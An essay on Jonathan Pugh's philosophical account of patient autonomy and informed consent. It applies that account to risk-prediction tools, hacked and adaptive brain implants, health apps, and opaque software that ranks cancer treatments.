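# Jonathan Pugh on AI Decision Support and Patient Autonomy in Medicine

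## Informed consent and Pugh's account of autonomy

Jonathan Pugh is a philosopher at the University of Oxford who works on personal autonomy (people's capacity to govern their own lives) and informed consent in medicine. He is Deputy Director of Public Philosophy at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, a centre for practical ethics, where he leads a project on predictive technologies and the future of insurance. *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics* (Pugh, 2020) develops a theory of autonomy for medical ethics. The book grew out of doctoral research that the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Roger Crisp supervised.

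Medical software has made it a practical question whether a patient's choice is still their own when they accept a treatment that a program recommends. Pugh's theory bears on this question. He has discussed particular technologies elsewhere, for instance in a 2020 seminar, but any answer in his terms has to use the test in the book.

### Software and consent

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or patient a prediction, diagnosis or treatment recommendation and leaves the decision to a person. A typical program compares facts about the patient, such as age, test results and scans, with rules that experts wrote or with patterns in earlier patients' records. It then returns a risk score or a suggested treatment. Doctors can retrace the steps of some programs, but people cannot follow how a black-box model gets from input to output. Someone still has to ask for the patient's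 consent, whichever kind of program is used.

Informed consent is a patient's voluntary permission for a treatment, given with enough understanding of what the treatment involves. Bioethicists usually require that the doctor disclose the relevant facts, that the patient understand them and have the mental capacity to use them to decide, and that nobody force or trick the patient into agreeing. *Becoming partners, retaining autonomy*, a paper on precision medicine, describes such consent as "autonomous authorization" of what others do to one's body.

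It is less clear whether the patient must also be rational, and Pugh points out that the law of England and Wales gives some support to both answers. Under the Montgomery ruling on medical negligence, a doctor must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think significant, and anything the doctor should realise this particular patient would think significant. In an earlier case, Lord Donaldson held that a competent patient may refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". But the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires that patients be able to weigh information to have capacity, and one judge found that a woman with anorexia lacked capacity because her fear of gaining weight overpowered every other thought.

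### Why tie autonomy to rationality?

Most medical ethicists start from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* made respect for autonomy one of four basic principles. On their view, people act autonomously when they act intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences that determine what they do. This standard is deliberately modest. *Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* explains that bioethicists appeal to autonomy mainly to prevent paternalism, and that a demanding ideal would give doctors an excuse to overrule people.

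Pugh accepts that danger but adds that too lax a theory gives harmful decisions an authority that only autonomous decisions deserve. He thinks Beauchamp and Childress go wrong over controlling influences because they list coercion, manipulation, addiction and psychiatric disorder without explaining what these have in common, or why love and moral conviction, which can also leave a person feeling unable to do otherwise, do not belong on the list.

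Pugh's test case is Jane, a drug addict who values her marriage and career, knows that the drugs are destroying both, and takes them while feeling that the craving does not reflect what she really wants. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained such cases by saying that Jane does not want to be moved by the desire that moves her. But a desire about one's desires can itself be a stray impulse, and if it needs the support of a still higher desire, that desire needs support too, and so on without end. Pugh therefore appeals to the person's judgements about what is worth having. Adapting a theory by Laura Waddell Ekstrom, he argues that preferences based on such judgements can be truly her own when they cohere with her other preferences and beliefs, because a coherent set tends to last and is supported by reasons. The set can change, but only gradually if she is to remain recognisably herself.

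Pugh's account sets two conditions for an autonomous decision. First, the patient must not hold irrational beliefs about information that is material to the decision. Second, she must endorse the desire that moves her, and must do so because of rational beliefs that, if true, would give her a reason to pursue what she desires. That endorsement must also fit the rest of her character, so that she has sufficient reason to keep it when she compares it with competing preferences.

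Pugh asks only that people respond well to apparent reasons, which come from beliefs that would give them real reasons if true, since nobody has access to all the facts. Someone who drinks from a kitchen tap without knowing that the water is contaminated has a good apparent reason to drink, even though her real reasons all count against it. Pugh is stricter about where reasons come from. Following Derek Parfit, he holds that facts about the object of a desire give us reason to pursue it, and that wanting something gives us no reason by itself. A woman who wants to smoke because it will damage her health, and sees no further good in that, is irrational however strongly she wants it. A pure whim also fails his standard, because it expresses nothing she cares about.

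Beyond that, the standard is fairly low. A person needs a sufficient reason for the choice, but it need not be their best one. For example, a man who thinks time with his family is slightly more valuable than a medical career can still choose the career autonomously.

### Deciding, acting and planning a life

All this concerns decisional autonomy, or self-government in forming a decision. Pugh divides it into a cognitive element, which covers beliefs and understanding, and a reflective element, which covers the endorsement of desires. Practical autonomy, by contrast, is the ability to act on one's decisions. A terminally ill patient who has carefully decided to end her life, but lives in a country where euthanasia is illegal, has decisional autonomy but lacks practical autonomy.

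Practical autonomy does not require success, since no one could meet that requirement. For abilities that come in degrees, Pugh proposes that a person's failure does not show she lacked the freedom to pursue her aim if she could have succeeded with the same ability in slightly different circumstances. Having more options does not always increase practical autonomy either. Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens and survive. He becomes better able to do what he has decided to do by giving up the freedom to do something else.

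Pugh also distinguishes local autonomy, which a person has over a single decision or act, from global autonomy, which she has over long-term goals and projects. Making each choice autonomously is not enough for global autonomy. For example, someone who wants both to live healthily and to become a gourmand may choose autonomously each time she switches between the two, yet defeat both projects. This distinction is likely to be the more awkward one for software that advises people every day, since a person could freely agree to every suggestion and still drift away from her own plans.

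### What a patient has to know

Pugh calls some true beliefs "decisionally necessary", meaning that without them a person cannot connect her values with her options, even roughly. His example is a man who agrees to a vasectomy without understanding that it will make him infertile. Pugh doubts that this man is consenting to a vasectomy at all, since he does not understand what he is choosing. But a patient who wrongly believes that an operation will cure her may still have decided autonomously. A person can therefore decide autonomously despite false beliefs about many things, including how the future will go, but not despite false beliefs about the defining features of her options.

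In ordinary life people bear some responsibility for informing themselves. Because patients know far less than their doctors and trust them, much of that responsibility passes to the doctor as a presumed duty to disclose whatever the patient needs for an autonomous decision. Pugh describes a physician who accurately tells Maurice, a man with motor neurone disease, that he will grow weaker and that staff will keep him comfortable. Maurice concludes that his illness is not very serious. On Pugh's account, the physician has deceived him by omission, whether or not the physician meant to.

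The doctor must therefore convey at least those features of each option that the patient needs to know to tell how it bears on what she values. A longer leaflet does not necessarily meet this minimum. Respect for autonomy gives the doctor much less reason to include technical detail that doesn't help the patient make that connection.

Pugh also rejects the idea that doctors should only give patients the facts and keep their opinions to themselves. A doctor who asks a patient why she ranks her options as she does, or urges her to consider reasons she seems to have overlooked, can make her decision more autonomous, even if she does not change her mind. If a patient refuses a life-saving injection because the needle will hurt, the doctor may argue with her, but must take care that she is weighing reasons and has not simply given in.

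### Manipulation, deception and coercion

Rational persuasion works through a person's beliefs about the world and about what is good. Pugh defines psychological manipulation as changing what a person wants while bypassing those beliefs. A doctor who tells a patient to "think of your family" may be reminding her of a reason she has. A doctor who tells her that all the other patients do as they are told is playing on her wish to be a good patient. Manipulation need not be secret. A person can also make an implanted desire her own if she later examines it and finds that it fits her values.

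Information can mislead through its wording as well as its content. In an example Pugh takes from Savulescu, lung cancer patients can have surgery, which kills 10 per cent of them immediately, or radiotherapy, which kills none immediately. After five years, 66 per cent of the surgery patients have died, against 78 per cent of the radiotherapy patients. Patients find surgery much more attractive when the doctor presents these figures as chances of living rather than chances of dying. A patient whose preference flips with the wording is being irrational. Since every doctor has to choose some wording, Pugh suggests asking the patient to explain her choice as a check.

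Pugh's most unusual claim here is that neither manipulation nor deception requires intent. If autonomy depends on having certain beliefs and on endorsing one's desires, then anything that removes those beliefs or that endorsement undermines autonomy, whether it is a lie, an honest mistake or an illness. He makes this argument about people and diseases, but it extends naturally to a computer program, which could leave a patient with a false belief about her options without anyone intending to mislead her.

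Coercion is different, as Pugh illustrates with two cases. Alan's doctor tells him that he will suffer serious pain from an underlying condition unless he takes a drug that will make his hair fall out. Bernie is healthy, but someone threatens to inflict similar pain on him unless he takes the drug. Both men agree to take it for excellent reasons, but only Alan consents. Bernie can still reason well, and the person threatening him relies on that. But Bernie is no longer free from domination, because another person has deliberately changed his options so that he must either obey or be punished.

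Anyone who declines an ordinary offer can stay in their existing situation, so a payment is not coercive just because it is large. An offer can be coercive if the person making it put the recipient in a vulnerable position or is keeping her there.

### A knee replacement

Suppose that Ruth, who is seventy, has severe arthritis in one knee. She can have the joint replaced or continue with physiotherapy and painkillers. She understands that the surgeon will fit an artificial joint, that recovery will take months and that a small number of patients suffer serious complications. She has long valued walking in the hills with her grandchildren, and she judges that being able to continue is worth a difficult recovery. Nobody has pressured her. The hospital can offer her the operation, and she chooses to have it. Her decision meets each of Pugh's conditions and serves a long-term plan of her own.

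Small changes to the case could make Ruth's decision non-autonomous. If she thinks the surgeon will only rinse out the joint, she lacks a decisionally necessary belief, even if nobody lied to her. If she hears that anaesthesia carries some risk of death and infers that she will probably die, she reasons badly from accurate information. If she judges the case for surgery overwhelming but refuses because of a dread of hospitals that she considers groundless, she acts on a desire that conflicts with her own view of her reasons. If she agrees because the surgeon has made her feel awkward for asking questions, he has manipulated her. If her son threatens to throw her out of the house unless she has the operation, he has coerced her, even if complying is sensible.

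Ruth might also decide well but find that the hospital has closed its waiting list, which would leave her decisional autonomy intact but not her practical autonomy. Or she might have the operation and then skip her exercises morning after morning, each time for a reason that seems good enough. Although she makes every choice herself, by spring she can no longer manage the hills.

### Whose values count?

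Theories like this draw two kinds of criticism. The first comes from relational theorists, who stress that people form their values, and exercise their autonomy, through relationships and social institutions. *Relational autonomy*, a systematic review of the ethics literature on end-of-life care, found that authors often present the idea as a reply to an individualistic view that they trace to Descartes, Locke, Kant and Mill.

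Pugh agrees with relational theorists on most points. He accepts that reasons can concern other people, that values usually come from other people, and that nobody learns to reason alone. He disagrees with those who hold that certain values, such as a wish for cosmetic surgery that reflects an oppressive ideal of beauty, cannot be a woman's own however firmly she endorses them. Under his own procedural theory, whether a value is hers depends on how she holds it, and no particular value is ruled out. He fears that ruling out particular values would allow paternalism in the name of autonomy.

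The opposite complaint is that a rationality test allows paternalism too. Doctors value health highly, so a patient who values it less will seem irrational to them, and they will stop treating the decision as the patient's. Pugh replies with two smokers who both know the risks. Jim thinks the pleasure of smoking is worth the risk of a shorter life. Other people may weigh the two differently, but there is no precise ranking of pleasure against long life that would make him wrong, so his choice can be autonomous. Jimmy believes he has stronger reason to stop but smokes anyway. His autonomy is in doubt because he acts against his own judgement, not because a doctor disagrees with him.

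That answers the crude version of the complaint, but some outside judgement is still needed because Pugh also requires people to hold their beliefs about value rationally. A depressed patient who is convinced that his life is worthless, despite any evidence that others care about him, may lack autonomy even though his desires fit his convictions perfectly. Somebody has to distinguish him from a patient who has reached a bleak conclusion after careful thought, and doctors will not always get this right. *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* proposes avoiding this difficulty by using competence to decide when others must leave a patient's choice alone, and relying less on the concept of autonomy. Pugh keeps the richer concept and puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies that a choice is autonomous. Even Jim might be irrational if he favours today's pleasure merely because it is near,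 but a critic would have to show that this is so, not just that smoking is bad for him.

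## Brain implants and health apps: Pugh's applications from 2017 to 2020

Between 2017 and 2020 Pugh wrote or spoke about a police tool for predicting crime, electrical brain implants and health apps. None of these recommends treatments to doctors. But he applied the distinctions between decisional and practical autonomy and between local and global autonomy to the implants and the apps, and he argued that the same device can strengthen one part of a person's autonomy while weakening another.

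### Predicting crime

In June 2017 the police in Durham, in the north of England, were planning to use a program called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool to help decide whether to keep suspects in custody. According to media reports, its predictions in a two-year trial were 98 per cent accurate for low risk and 88 per cent accurate for high risk. In a blog post about the plan, *Using AI to Predict Criminal Offending*, Pugh and his Oxford colleague Tom Douglas point out that such a tool can label someone who will not offend as high-risk (a false positive) or someone who will offend as low-risk (a false negative). They add that reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other.

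Deciding which mistake matters more is an ethical question, and Pugh and Douglas think the answer depends on what happens to the people the tool labels high-risk. A prisoner wrongly denied parole serves the rest of a sentence that he deserved anyway, if it was proportionate. Detaining a suspect whom no court has convicted is much worse, and worse still where jails are inhumane. The Durham tool leaned towards caution, which protects the public but is worse for harmless suspects.

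*Algorithmic risk assessment tools in criminal justice*, a later submission of evidence by Douglas, Davies and colleagues, including Pugh, adds that the reliability of a high-risk label also depends on how common offending is. Suppose a tool gives this label to nine in ten people who will offend and one in ten who will not. If 500 people in a group of 1,000 will offend, the tool correctly labels 450 of them high-risk and wrongly labels 50 others, so 90 per cent of its high-risk labels are right. If only 50 will offend, it labels 45 correctly and 95 wrongly, so about two thirds of its high-risk labels are wrong.

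The same trade-off applies to medical tests. A hospital that sets a low threshold for suspecting cancer will miss fewer tumours but send more healthy people for biopsies. Patients may reasonably disagree about how to weigh missed tumours against unnecessary biopsies, so whoever sets the threshold makes a value judgement on their behalf.

### Hacking a brain implant

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders with electrical pulses. A surgeon places electrodes in a chosen part of the brain and runs wires under the skin to a pulse generator, usually in the chest. The generator has a small processor and a radio antenna, so a clinician can wirelessly adjust the strength, length and frequency of the pulses. Patients have a simpler controller that works within limits the clinician sets. Researchers have also tried the treatment for depression and anorexia.

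The radio link might also let someone take control of the implant without permission. In *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) ask how this would affect a patient's autonomy. They knew of no such attack on a brain stimulator, though there were documented attacks on insulin pumps and pacemakers. An attacker could simply switch the device off, but one who knew the patient's condition might weaken her control over her impulses, alter her mood, or use stimulation to reward her for behaving as the attacker wanted.

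Pugh and colleagues compare internalist theories of autonomy, on which a desire is a person's own if it survives her scrutiny, with externalist theories, on which it also matters how she came to have it. They do not choose one theory, and go on to work through the cases of three imaginary patients.

Pugh and colleagues describe Alex, a Parkinson's patient whose implant works very well until a malicious hacker takes control of it. If the hacker stops the stimulation, Alex may want to do the same things as before but be unable to do them, so he loses practical autonomy. They don't consider this a new problem, since hacking a pacemaker could have the same effect. Starting stimulation can also reduce practical autonomy if a patient has validly refused it, because it frustrates her decision even if she can then move more freely. They compare her to a patient who refuses painkillers because she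 would rather be lucid and in pain than comfortable and delirious.

Betty agreed to stimulation for severe anorexia and began to eat better. She now wants to stop the stimulation because she regards anorexia as part of who she is, and her worried parents wonder whether they could take control of the device. The case tests decisional autonomy. On an internalist theory, if Betty reflects while the stimulator is on and endorses her desire to eat, she eats autonomously, even if someone else turned it on. An externalist can reply that she might well object to how she acquired that desire. The externalist might even count her refusal as autonomous, if she accepts the process that led to it.

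Betty's case shows why Pugh and colleagues think outside control could sometimes enhance part of a person's autonomy. Stimulation might weaken a compulsion enough for her to think about it, or strengthen a desire that she endorses but cannot act on. They give a similar example of a sex offender who has an implant to reduce his urges but cannot be relied on to start it in time. Someone who starts it for him may be helping him act as he wants if he rejects those urges. Otherwise, that person is frustrating his plans and needs another justification, such as public safety.

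Under Pugh's own theory, people can adopt an implanted desire if it fits their values, so the answer in Betty's case depends on what stimulation changes. If it quiets a compulsion and Betty then judges much as she did before she fell ill, her parents have a fairly good argument that she decides more autonomously when stimulated. The argument is weaker if stimulation changes what she thinks is worth having, because her values would then change whenever the device was switched on or off. Even the stronger argument does not entitle her parents to take over her decisions. Pugh and colleagues say that if doctors should respect what Betty wants when the device is off, then stimulating her without consent seriously violates her freedom.

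Carl also has Parkinson's, and stimulation makes him hypersexual, which is a rare side effect. He uses it only at home, but a hacker switches it on while he is in town, and he sexually harasses someone. Afterwards he doubts whether he can ever be sure that his actions are his own. Pugh and colleagues connect his case with freedom from domination, which a person lacks whenever someone else holds arbitrary power over them, even if that power is never used, as with a slave whose kind owner gives no orders. On this view, the possibility of hacking might be enough to make a patient unfree. Taken literally, that seems too strong, since a determined stranger could interfere with almost anybody, but it is more plausible if attacks are common and hard to detect. In that case, a device implanted to improve a patient's autonomy would also give him reason to doubt that he had any.

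### Consent and self-adjusting implants

If a patient has authorised someone else to run the stimulator, that person is not a hacker, and most of the worry about autonomy disappears. But a man who accepted an implant on the understanding that he alone would control it has not agreed to let the police control it. Pugh and colleagues add that doctors may need to tell patients about the risk of hacking before they consent, especially if attacks become easier.

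In a case reported in a Dutch medical journal, brain stimulation relieved a 62-year-old man's severe Parkinson's symptoms but made him manic, and drugs did not help. While he was competent, his doctors asked him to choose between continuing the stimulation and living in a psychiatric ward, or stopping it and spending the rest of his life in bed. He chose the stimulation. Pugh and colleagues interpret this as a locally autonomous decision to give up the ability to make such decisions later, for the sake of a goal that mattered more to him. They compare him to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer has suggested that the man may have felt more himself when stimulated. In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Pugh and colleagues call this speculative because it rests on her interpretation rather than the patient's testimony.

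A closed-loop stimulator reads signals from the brain and uses an algorithm to determine when to send pulses. Like hacking, this can take the patient out of the decision. Pugh and colleagues ask whether replacing a patient's judgement with an algorithm, with her consent, always respects her autonomy more than letting a well-meaning person take over without her consent, but they leave the question open. Consent is a reason to say yes, since it separates Alex's surgeon from Alex's hacker. But a patient who consents to an algorithm agrees in advance to many decisions that she will never see, and she needs some idea of what they will be like.

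Patients now face this choice in practice. Medtronic (2025) has won US approval for a stimulator that adjusts itself in real time to the brain activity of people with Parkinson's. According to *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a clinical review, doctors are still unsure which patients will benefit, which makes fully informed consent harder. The review recommends transparency, fallback options and continued involvement of the patient. On Pugh's account, a fallback would protect practical autonomy because it would let a patient act on a change of mind.

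### Three arguments for health apps

On 26 November 2020 Pugh spoke at a University of Oxford seminar on whether AI threatens human autonomy. The other speakers were Carina Prunkl, who works on the ethics and governance of AI, and Jessica Morley, a researcher who had advised the British health department on technology.

Prunkl began by distinguishing making a decision from carrying it out. She recalled reading about a hugging robot, built by Japanese engineers, that prevented one of them from leaving the room. The engineer had decided to leave but could not act on her decision. Prunkl also warned against treating every influence as a threat. People do change their preferences to match a program's recommendations, but they also watch films their friends recommend, so a critic has to explain what makes the program worse. Dependence on technology does not always reduce autonomy either, since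 a wheelchair makes its user more autonomous. She thought that nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, each need to be judged in context. Nudging someone to undergo treatment is different from nudging them to keep playing games on their phone.

Pugh then made the case for health apps and wearable devices. His examples were Fitbit, a bracelet that counts steps and measures heart rate, and mySugr, an app in which people with diabetes record their blood glucose and what they eat. Early versions of such tools only monitored their users, but developers were starting to add AI that makes personal recommendations.

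Pugh's first argument was that these tools can improve understanding. Someone planning an exercise routine can choose better if she knows how active she is and how her heart responds. He admitted that consumer devices are often inaccurate, though he hoped engineers would eventually fix this.

His second argument was that the tools may help people stick to long-term goals. Many people, for example, want to be fit but dislike exercise. Fitbit awards badges for reaching milestones, and mySugr presents diabetes as a monster that the user tames through healthy behaviour. By helping people achieve the goals for which they signed up, these methods may increase their global autonomy. Pugh cautioned that the methods may also manipulate people into particular actions that they would not endorse on reflection. He asked how much this would matter, and suggested that the gain in global autonomy might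 outweigh the loss of local autonomy.

Finally, Pugh argued that having more responsibility for one's own care can foster autonomy, much as parents foster it by letting children make more decisions as they grow up. Doctors have traditionally been responsible for making sure that patients can choose autonomously, and apps may also shift some of that responsibility to patients. He accepted that some patients do not want more responsibility, particularly if other people will then hold them accountable for the results.

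The chair, Peter Millican, asked whether more accurate information would nearly always make people more autonomous. Pugh said it would not, because people can have more information without understanding more. A health app can collect far more data than anyone could take in, so someone has to make value judgements about what to leave out and how to present the rest. Wording matters here, as it did with the lung cancer figures. A user with a target of 10,000 steps may feel better about her day if the app reports "8,000 steps done" rather than "2,000 steps short of your target".

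Pugh thought that manipulation through AI works in a familiar way, by exploiting weaknesses in human decision-making that advertisers have known about for years. But he thought the threat was greater, because AI can influence people far more pervasively and use their personal data to target them individually. He therefore argued that medical ethicists, who have tended to treat privacy and autonomy separately, should consider them together.

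### Morley on empowerment

Morley offered to dampen the enthusiasm by questioning the assumption, common in National Health Service (NHS) policy, that giving people data about their health empowers them to look after it. She and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had already criticised this assumption in *The Limits of Empowerment* (2019), where they object that the policy documents never explain how the data are supposed to empower people.

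An app can only classify someone as unhealthy by comparing her with a baseline that somebody has chosen. The target of 10,000 steps a day, for example, is based on little more than the idea that some activity is better than none. Morley added that baselines often come from the groups that medicine has studied most, and may not suit people with different bodies or backgrounds. Users rarely know any of this, and see only repeated reminders that they have fallen short. Morley and Floridi call this "hyper-nudging", because algorithms keep adjusting what users see about themselves to steer them.

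Morley's other main objection was that people may know what to do but be unable to do it. A parent with small children and no childcare cannot go for a run, and some people cannot find or afford fresh food. If the health service has told such people they are now in charge of their health, it can blame them as "bad users" when they do not improve.

In Morley and Floridi's terms, the policy promotes "procedural" autonomy, which concerns the decision, but health depends on "relational" autonomy, which concerns whether people's circumstances let them act. Pugh's framework already covers this case, because the parent has decisional autonomy but lacks practical autonomy. The objection is therefore stronger against the policy than against his framework. But it limits his first argument, since better understanding may not make a person more able to act.

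Morley also questioned whether people can give informed consent to using most health apps. App stores offered more than 300,000 of them, few backed by good evidence, and some had advised people with severe psychological problems to drink hard liquor.

Pugh agreed that apps need regulation and that the 10,000-step target is poor. But he pointed out that good research supports the NHS guideline of 150 minutes of exercise a week. Family doctors have to rely on what patients tell them about their exercise, and patients probably exaggerate. A reliable device could measure exercise properly and offer advice that doctors have no time to give. Pugh thought that patients could take on this small share of responsibility without becoming wholly accountable for their health.

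This is a sensible answer to the charge that the baselines are arbitrary. But it mostly shows that apps could improve people's health and save doctors' time, not that they could make anyone more autonomous. A busy parent with good evidence that 150 minutes of exercise is healthy still has to decide how much of her week to give to it.

Later research lends some support to Morley. *Mobile health technology and empowerment* (2024) lists the availability of good choices among the requirements for empowerment, along with knowledge, control and responsibility. In interviews for *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Health Care*, many clinicians feared that constant data would overwhelm patients, and ethicists feared that patients would be blamed when they failed to improve. *Planning for the Unexpected and Unintended Effects of mHealth Interventions*,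 a systematic review, found that most of the unintended effects of health apps were negative. This finding leaves out the apps' intended effects, so it does not show that they do more harm than good.

Judging when an app has given patients a job that belongs to doctors is also harder than it looks. Cohen, in *Shifting Tasks, Shifting Baselines*, observes that in many Asian hospitals relatives do work that nurses do in the United States. Cohen also doubts that regulating more apps as medical devices would guarantee good evidence. Most AI devices reach the American market because their makers have shown them to be substantially equivalent to an earlier device, which may never have been properly tested.

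Morley and Floridi propose keeping health apps but treating them as "digital companions" that let people take more or less control as their circumstances change. Someone who has had diabetes for years may want to manage it alone, while someone frightened by a new symptom may want the app to send the results straight to a doctor. This would also help the patients Pugh mentioned who do not want more responsibility. Morley said at the seminar that a decision to let someone else decide can be autonomous.

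### Trading a local loss for a global gain

The Dutch patient is the best support for Pugh's suggestion that a gain in global autonomy can outweigh a local loss. He gave up most of his ability to make competent decisions, yet it is hard to believe that he would have governed his life better confined to bed. But he made the trade himself, while competent, and he could not have had both competence and mobility. A Fitbit user has usually chosen to exercise more without knowing how the company designed its rewards, and she could perhaps have exercised without them. The Dutch case shows that people may trade away some of their own autonomy, but not that a company may make that trade for them.

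The 2018 paper gives another reason for caution. If global gains could simply outweigh local losses, a large enough improvement in a patient's abilities would justify stimulating her after she had refused. Pugh and colleagues reject this, holding that it matters how much the patient herself values being able to move more freely and not being stimulated.

Suppose Owen buys a fitness tracker so that he can walk a coastal path with his daughter next summer. On wet evenings, he goes out because the tracker warns him that he is about to lose his thirty-day streak. He thinks the streak is silly but is glad of it. This involves hardly any local loss, because Owen is using the streak on himself, as Odysseus used the ropes. By spring, though, he is ignoring his daughter's calls so that he can finish his steps, and he is walking on a sprained ankle. His step count is higher than ever, but he is now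 less likely to manage the walk he bought the tracker for.

Pugh's suggestion is therefore most convincing when the goal is the user's own and she would still accept the app's methods if someone explained them to her. Morley's criticism of baselines casts doubt on the first condition, since someone aiming for 10,000 steps may have taken that goal from the device. The suggestion also depends on the methods working. Pugh gave no figures for how long badges and monsters keep people exercising, and if the effect wears off after a few weeks, users will have put up with the manipulation for little benefit.

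## Opaque recommendations: explanation, disclosure and deference from 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, bioethicists have argued about what patients need to know when software recommends a cancer treatment to their doctor. This software affects a much bigger decision than a fitness tracker does, and while people usually notice a tracker, patients may never learn that anyone used the software.

Pugh does not seem to have joined this argument. The works that PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists under his name cover subjects from gene drives to vaccine mandates, but apparently not software that recommends treatment. The nearest is a 2017 paper on tools for predicting violence, in which Douglas, Pugh and colleagues call for better data on the tools' accuracy, partly to prevent excessive reliance on their scores. Readers therefore have to infer Pugh's view of treatment recommendations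 from his book, his seminar remarks and two papers on what doctors should tell patients.

### Who ranks the treatments?

In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that ranked treatments for individual cancer patients. Any such ranking depends on a view about what matters, such as how to weigh a longer life against the suffering a treatment causes. McDougall worries that a program may apply the same unstated view to every patient. This would return medicine to the paternalism it has tried to leave behind, with a computer instead of a doctor deciding what is best for the patient. She proposes "value-flexible" software, which would rank treatments according to each patient's priorities.

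The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall confuses AI in general with machine learning, and that she overlooks how machine learning could use large amounts of data to personalise treatment. His third objection, the most important here, is that a program that gives evidence-based advice has not made a decision, because the doctor and patient can still reject the advice.

Pugh thinks doctors should give advice. But a patient needs to know what the advice is based on to reject it for good reasons. She can ask a doctor why he prefers surgery, and he may admit that he always puts survival first. When a program ranks her treatments, she can learn its priorities only if its developers have published them.

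Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, use Pugh's account to revisit this exchange. They argue that how Watson presents its results might affect decisional autonomy, while how it produces knowledge might affect practical autonomy. The first claim is easy to accept, since a patient who sees one treatment labelled as the best may stop comparing it with the others. The second is less obvious. If the research behind a program recorded survival but not whether patients could go back to work, a patient who cares most about working again will struggle to find the treatment that suits her. On Pugh's definitions, that seems to be at least as much a gap in her understanding as an obstacle to acting on a decision.

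Debrabander and Mertes also suggest measuring the effect with a test used by researchers who study decision aids, which help patients compare treatments. These researchers check whether patients end up with the option that fits their values. The same test would work for Watson, but it would not quite measure autonomy in Pugh's sense, because a patient who obeys the program without thinking may happen to get a treatment that suits her.

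Language models make McDougall's problem harder because their developers do not write down a ranking of medical outcomes that anyone could publish. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, instead measure the models' values from their clinical decisions.

### A prostate cancer decision

Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, began a 2020 article on informed consent and medical AI with the example of a man who has prostate cancer. He can have his prostate removed or choose active surveillance, which means regular tests and treatment only if the cancer progresses. His doctor recommends surgery and explains its risks, including incontinence. She does not mention that a machine-learning system produced the recommendation.

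Some invented figures show what the system might be hiding. Suppose that 97 per cent of men like this patient survive if they have surgery and 96 per cent if they choose surveillance. Surgery leaves 20 per cent of them incontinent, against 5 per cent with surveillance. The program gives survival a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, and gives avoiding incontinence the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. It then scores the options as follows:

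- Surgery: 0.97*w* + 0.80(1 − *w*)
- Surveillance: 0.96*w* + 0.95(1 − *w*)

Survival is one percentage point higher with surgery than with surveillance, but continence is fifteen points lower. Surgery therefore scores higher only if 0.01*w* is greater than 0.15(1 − *w*). This requires *w* to exceed 0.9375, so survival must count for more than fifteen times as much as continence. At a weight of 0.95, surgery scores 0.9615 and surveillance 0.9595, but at 0.90 surveillance scores higher, by 0.959 to 0.953.

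The medical evidence is the same in both cases and only the weight has changed. No clinical trial could show which weight is correct. A father of young children might put survival far above everything else, while a man of eighty might not. Real patients care about more than two outcomes, and few could state their priorities as a number, but a program that ranks treatments has to trade outcomes against each other.

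If the doctor gives her patient all four percentages, he can choose between the options without knowing how the program weighs survival against continence, because he can weigh them himself. If she tells him only that surgery is the recommended treatment for men like him, he needs to know that the recommendation gives survival far more weight than continence. This is an inference from Pugh's minimum standard for disclosure.

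Whether Graham decides autonomously is less clear if he hears the percentages but follows the recommendation anyway, mistakenly believing that the program has taken his priorities into account. He probably passes Pugh's test, because his mistake need not be irrational and he knows what surgery is and what it might do to him. But his doctor has left him with a false impression about something that matters to his choice. On Pugh's view, she can deceive him this way without meaning to, and perhaps without knowing the weight herself.

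### Should the doctor mention the software?

Cohen asked whether the doctor had to tell her patient about the system at all. On his reading of American law, doctors are generally not liable for failing to mention software that helped them form a recommendation. He thought the case for telling patients was stronger if they asked, if the system was especially opaque or had an outsized role in the decision, or if the hospital used it to save money. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* reported that ethicists had reached no consensus on whether consent requires doctors to disclose the use of an opaque algorithm.

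The disclosure thesis is the claim that clinicians are ethically obliged to tell patients when they use machine learning in their care. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) identifies four arguments for it and finds them all unconvincing. One is based on the software's risks, and another on patients' rights, such as a right to refuse care that a machine has planned. The materiality argument is that patients would think the use of machine learning significant, and the autonomy argument is that they cannot decide autonomously without knowing about it.

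Pugh's work on other kinds of disclosure suggests that he would agree in part. *A principle‐based framework for disclosing a psychosis risk diagnosis* (Zhang, McConnell and colleagues, 2022), which Pugh co-wrote, considers patients whom a standard interview has identified as at high risk of psychosis. About 26 per cent of them develop it within three years, roughly sixty times the rate in the general population. The label may frighten or stigmatise people who would never have become ill, but Zhang and colleagues favour telling patients in the vast majority of cases.

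They distinguish two reasons for disclosure. A patient may need the information to make an autonomous decision, or she may simply want it. This distinction weakens the autonomy argument for the disclosure thesis. If his four percentages are sound, Graham can compare surgery with surveillance without knowing that software produced them. He may still want to know, and that gives his doctor a different reason to tell him.

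A 2024 paper by Pugh and the bioethicist David Resnik makes it easier to judge how far that second reason extends. They consider whether doctors should tell patients about the environmental impact of their treatments. They think this can help patients who have clearly expressed environmental concerns, but that others may feel judged or manipulated. They conclude that doctors have no general duty to tell everyone. By analogy, Pugh would probably reject a rule that doctors must always mention machine learning, but expect them to tell a patient who asks or has made it clear that she cares.

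The analogy is imperfect, because a treatment's carbon footprint doesn't affect how well it will work for the patient, whereas a program can be wrong about her or rank her options by someone else's priorities. If Graham's doctor is merely passing on the program's recommendation, Graham has a stronger claim to be told where it came from.

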